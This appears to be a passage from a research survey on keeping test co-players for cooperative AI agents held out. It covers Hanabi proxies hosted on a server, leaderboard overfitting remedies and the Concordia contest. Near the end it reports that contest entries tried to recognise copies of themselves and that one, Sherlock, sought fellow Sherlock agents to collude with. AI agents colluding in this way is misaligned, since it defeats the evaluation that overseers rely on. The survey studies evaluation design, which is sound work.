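Only behaviour cloning kept the same rank across the three sets of partners, although the paper describes the agents' relative performance as stable. CooT came third with the original partners, second with the next set and first with the last. Hidden-utility self-play led in the first two sets and fell to third in the last. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since each result comes from three training runs and CooT's standard deviation in the third set was 12.9. The retest supports the claim that behaviour cloning is weaker with these partners, but not any particular order among the other three agents.

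The partners all come from training on event rewards, and changing the selection also doesn't test whether that shared origin matters. The results with people are more useful for that, because people don't share it. Hidden-utility self-play had the highest average with the original partners and the lowest with people, as one would expect if it had benefited from training with partners made in the same way as the test partners. But CooT and behaviour cloning also learned from games with such partners, and both ranked higher with people than with the original set, so familiarity can't explain the whole pattern. CooT's lead with people is better evidence than its results with any of the three sets that it can adapt to partners from outside the pool.

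### Strategies in a language model's training data

When developers build an agent from a language model, the model's training data may already include a test bot's code, a paper about the bot or a discussion of how to beat it. Tit-for-tat is one of the best-known strategies in game theory, so a model that cooperates with it could be following advice from its training data instead of inferring the rule from the bot's moves. The same concern applies to programs from the rock-paper-scissors competitions of the early 2000s.

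A model that has read about a bot may still score poorly against it. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, a model that knew all 43 programs would still have to work out which one it was facing and apply the right counter-strategy over many rounds. Researchers therefore can't tell from a score whether the model had seen the code, since a model that scores well may have either recalled a published strategy or discovered the pattern itself.

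Scripted bots can leak through training data more easily than learned policies because language models learn from text. A reader can learn a great deal about a bot's behaviour from a plain description, but almost nothing from a neural network's weights. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains, for example, that some Prisoner's Dilemma bots cooperate until another player has defected twice and then defect in every later interaction. A model that has read this could plan to defect once without provoking retaliation. The organisers also said they would publish the 51 held-out scenarios, which would give developers access to them and could eventually add them to later models' training data.

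## Which safeguards keep a test population held out?

Once an evaluator publishes the test co-players, keeping them held out depends on developers choosing not to train with them. Evaluators can avoid this dependence by keeping the co-players on a server, where tested agents can play with them but nobody can download them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues describe such a service for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025).

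### Co-players on a server

The challenge has four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues trained them on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They first cloned the human play, then improved each clone with human-regularised reinforcement learning. The second step was necessary because the three-player clones scored zero in about 71 per cent of games with copies of themselves, compared with less than 1 per cent for the finished proxies.

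Developers receive only 3,079 of the human games. To test an agent, they register the experiment in advance and get a private key that works for one run of 1,000 games. The service shows the agent only what a player at the table would see, and the organisers publish the result on a leaderboard. Developers therefore can't train with the proxies for long or adjust an agent after each score, as long as the organisers don't issue a new key for every small revision.

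A server doesn't stop developers from making similar partners themselves, since the training method is public. The baseline results in the table (mean scores out of 25) give some idea of how much this would help.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Open games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
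| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| The proxies' own training method | Open games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Clone of human play | Open games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

Copying the proxies' training method was not enough to do well, because there were too few open games. Having all the withheld games helped much more. The best response to a clone then gained about 3 points in two-player games and 7 in three-player games, which is roughly the advantage a developer would get if the full data leaked.

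Some information about the test population is public anyway, including the conventions that the site's players share and all the human games follow. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, scored 9.91 in two-player games when its prompt described these conventions but 5.43 when it didn't. Each of its results comes from only 100 games, so its scores are less certain than the others.

Hosting requires the organisers to keep the service running, and it prevents developers from inspecting a co-player to find out why a game went wrong. Outsiders can't easily check the co-players' quality either. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their proxies would be direct play with people, which they have yet to do.

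Hosting the test population on a server generally protects learned policies better than it protects simple scripts. A developer could work out tit-for-tat from a handful of rounds, but 1,000 games would reveal only part of what a neural network would do in other situations.

### Co-players written by outsiders

Hiding the co-players doesn't help much if the same people design them and the tested agent, because both may reflect the same assumptions. Barrett, Stone and Kraus avoided this in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (2011) by using co-players that students had written.

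Barrett and colleagues tested their agent in the pursuit game, in which four predators chase a prey that moves at random on a grid. A player that walks off one side of the grid reappears on the other, so the predators must block the prey on all four sides. The tested agent replaces one member of a team. Barrett and colleagues wrote four kinds of predator themselves, but for a fair test they wanted teammates that their agent had no model of.

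Students in a workshop on agents submitted 41 programs for controlling predators. Barrett and colleagues kept the 12 that caught the prey within 15 steps on average on a five-by-five grid. The best student program took 4.05 steps, compared with 7.41 for the best of the researchers' own scripts. Another student's program, unlike any of the researchers' scripts, assigned each predator a fixed side of the prey to block. This works well when all four predators have matching assignments, but it can waste time when they start far from their assigned sides.

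According to the Learning Agents Research Group's project page, students wrote one set of teammates for a class project, without considering teamwork with strangers. This makes the test more demanding, because the programs have no special provision for an unfamiliar partner. Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues later extended the approach in *Making Friends on the Fly*, using more than 40 unfamiliar pursuit teams and seven teams from a simulated football league. Their agent assumes that new teammates somewhat resemble earlier ones, but the researchers did nothing to ensure this.

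Having outsiders write the programs reduces the influence of the agent's designer on the test, but the outsiders may still think alike. The workshop students all started from the same skeleton program. The competence threshold also removed 29 of the 41 submissions, including any weak teammates that a real agent might have to work with. Once the programs are public, developers can train with them like any other script.

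Having outsiders supply the co-players works particularly well for scripts, because each author can contribute a different idea. Outsiders who train learned policies with the same algorithm may add little variety, as Wolski and colleagues found with their 11 implementations of other-play.

### Limiting what a score reveals

Developers can still fit an agent to hidden co-players if they can submit it repeatedly and see the scores. Ordinary machine learning competitions have the same problem. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, calculates public scores from one part of the test data and the final ranking from another. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can become misleading.

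*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a simulated contest to show how repeated submissions can inflate a public score. Participants guess 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which determine the public score. A participant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The public score improves, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stays at about one half. The false improvement grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels behind the public score. A developer of cooperative agents can't take a vote over labels, but could combine many small rule changes that each happened to raise the score.

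Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives less feedback:

1. Score the new submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best score shown so far by more than a set margin, show the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the displayed score can change only about ten times, however many submissions a participant makes. Blum and Hardt prove that it stays close to the true score of the best submission so far. For k submissions and a test set of size n, a suitable margin keeps the error at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with k.

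Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. It also grows about eightfold each time the allowed error is halved.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, which compares a result on public data with the same result on hidden data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer sees the hidden result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the developer gets no more answers. The threshold for "close" also includes random noise, so that a developer can't find the hidden score by making tiny changes.

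Suppose an evaluator keeps some co-players public and others private, and sets the threshold for the gap between an agent's public and private scores at about 0.05. If an agent scores 0.80 with the public co-players and 0.78 with the private ones, the evaluator reports 0.80. If it instead scores 0.60 with the private ones, the evaluator reports a number near 0.60 and reduces the budget by one.

Dwork and colleagues prove that with enough hidden data, all the answers are accurate with high probability, even for an enormous number of questions, as long as few of them count against the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this condition as a limitation, because the number of bad results the method can handle grows only with the square of the amount of hidden data. The budget could run out quickly in a test with co-players, especially if developers train with the public ones. Most agents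 would then do better with the public co-players than with the private ones, and many of their submissions would count against the budget.

### Why more episodes don't help

Both proofs assume that the n hidden items are drawn independently from one distribution. In an image contest, each labelled picture can be one item. In a test of cooperation with strangers, each co-player is one item, because the evaluator wants to know how the agent does with partners outside the test. Extra episodes with the same co-players don't increase n.

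The Hanabi challenge therefore has at most two independent items for each number of players, not 1,000. Even two may be an overestimate, because the proxies in each pair play well together and probably share most of their conventions.

An evaluator can use the proofs to estimate how many co-players they would need. Suppose a developer makes 20 submissions, scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants to be 95 per cent sure that the error is at most 0.2.

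| Method | Independent co-players needed |
|---|---|
| Developer fixes all 20 agents before seeing any score | 84 |
| Ladder, with the best choice of margin | About 3,500 |
| Reusable holdout, with a budget of one | About 280,000 |

The figures come from the published formulas and are for the worst case, in which the developer uses the feedback as cleverly as possible. The formula for the reusable holdout is also looser than it needs to be. Real developers usually overfit much less. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking barely changed because little overfitting had occurred. Even so, test populations of a few dozen co-players are far too small for either guarantee.

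An evaluator could still use the Ladder without its guarantee. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin from the data, as the standard deviation of the difference between two submissions' results divided by √n. In the earlier example of 12 co-players, where each submission's score with a co-player had a random error of 0.2, the margin would be

√2 × 0.2 / √12 ≈ 0.08

Developers would no longer see changes of 0.02 and mistake them for progress, but they would also miss real improvements of that size. A lucky submission could still exceed the margin, so the Ladder makes it harder to tune an agent gradually but doesn't remove the advantage of choosing the best of many scores. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can remove this kind of error completely, even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

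Learned policies fit these methods better than scripts do, because an evaluator can train hundreds of them with randomly chosen rewards and seeds. The resulting policies are independent draws, but only from the partners that this training method produces. A hand-picked set of scripts isn't a random sample of any larger group. Selecting learned partners for variety, as ZSC-Eval does, also breaks the independence assumption.

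### Replacing the population

An evaluator can replace a test population that has been in use for too long. For learned policies, the easiest way is to rerun the same training code with new random seeds. An agent that had memorised the old co-players' individual habits would then lose its advantage, but one fitted to habits that the training method produces every time would not, so a good score with the new seeds wouldn't rule out leakage. Changing the rewards, the algorithm or the training partners would be a stronger check but would take more work.

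Writing a new script is harder than changing a number in an old one, because someone has to think of new behaviour. Melting Pot 2.0, for example, raised the number of cleaners that a Clean Up bot waits for. This would catch an agent that relied on the old number, but not one that had learned to try different numbers until the bot responded. A puppet allows both kinds of change.

Replacing the held-out co-players makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Suppose last year's best agent scored 0.70 with the old co-players and a new agent scores 0.65 with the new ones. The new agent may be worse, or the new co-players may be harder to work with. To find out, the evaluator can run last year's agent with the new co-players. If last year's agent scores 0.55, the new agent is better with this population.

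Adding 0.15 to every new score to put it on the old scale would be risky, because the change of co-players may affect some agents more than others. Even the ranking of the agents changed across Wang, Chuang and colleagues' three sets of Overcooked partners. An evaluator therefore needs to keep working copies of several older agents and rerun them all.

Evaluators can also keep a fixed public set of co-players alongside a private set that changes. In 2019, Bard and colleagues expected that researchers would eventually share standard pools of Hanabi agents, some for training and others for testing, so that results would be comparable. A fixed set lets researchers compare agents across years and lets developers investigate failures. The private set shows whether an improvement extends to unfamiliar co-players. If an agent improves by 0.10 on the public set over several versions but not at all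 on the private one, its developers have probably fitted it to the public co-players.

To compare older and newer versions of an agent, the evaluator has to run both with the same private set of co-players before replacing that set. The evaluator can then publish the retired set, which gives developers new material to study without revealing the co-players in the next test.

### The Concordia contest

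The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest let teams tune their agents on 12 held-out scenarios that later counted towards the final result. A successor contest in 2024 changed this rule and several others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents.

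In Concordia, a text-based simulation, agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The contest used five types of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and contestants playing social dilemmas on a reality show. The organisers wrote co-players based on familiar patterns of human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperating only when others do.

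Each team had to submit one agent for all five situations, whereas the winners in 2023 had written a separate program for each game. Every agent used the same language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams wrote only the code around it. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model, so teams couldn't win by spending more on computing.

Teams could submit an agent once a day for two months and see its scores from public scenarios. The final agents then played in held-out scenarios, with co-players that the teams hadn't seen. Last, the five best agents and a baseline called the rational agent played with one another. No team could have tuned its agent to the other finalists' final versions, because nobody knew who the finalists would be until submissions had closed.

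The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise how often an agent did better than others. A higher number is better.

| Agent | Held-out scenarios | Play among finalists |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 |
| FluffyAgent | 1577 | 1538 |
| Super Agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| CGCal | 1564 | 1561 |
| Loss Aversion Agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

MegaMind went from first place to last, and CGCal from fourth to first. The rank correlation between the two rounds is −0.14, so the first hardly predicted the second. But just 26 points separated first from fifth in the first round, and with a lead that size the higher-rated agent should do better only about 54 per cent of the time. Other ways of combining the second-round results put MegaMind fourth, but all of them kept CGCal, FluffyAgent and the Loss Aversion Agent in the top three.

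Using finalists as co-players combines two safeguards, because outsiders write the agents and the organisers choose them only after submissions close. This method works with scripts, learned policies or language models, since entrants decide what to build. But scores depend on who enters, so they aren't comparable across years. Five rival agents are also a small sample of possible partners.

Scores in the held-out scenarios averaged 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, which Smith and colleagues say may indicate overfitting to the public scenarios. Other possible reasons are that some held-out scenarios included uncooperative co-players, which the public scenarios hadn't, and that the organisers, according to complaints from participants,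 changed the evaluation model during the contest.

The organisers made the held-out versions of the five situations by changing the time, the place and the number of players. An agent tuned to haggle over fruit in the public version would therefore still have had some advantage in the final.

Information also leaked between teams. Many teams studied the leaderboard and tried to guess rivals' methods from their agents' names, and a few chose obscure names to prevent this. Two entries tried to recognise their own side, as the winning program had in 2023: Secret AIgent included a way to detect copies of itself, and Sherlock looked for other Sherlock agents to collude with. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the held-out scenarios, so recognition alone was not enough to do well, but the contest didn't test whether it helped.

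### Co-players that depend on a hosted model

If a prompted co-player's language model runs on a company's servers, the company may update or withdraw it. The evaluator would then be using a different test population, even with the same prompts. Scripts and saved neural networks don't have this problem.

An evaluator can prevent this by choosing a model with downloadable weights, such as Gemma 2, and keeping a copy. Smith and colleagues published the contest's code and the submitted agents, but note that others can reproduce the results only with the same language model. An evaluator who needs a hosted model can record its exact version and regularly rerun a few older agents with the co-players. A shift in those agents' scores would suggest that the model had changed, but the evaluator could not restore the old co-players if the company no longer offered that version.
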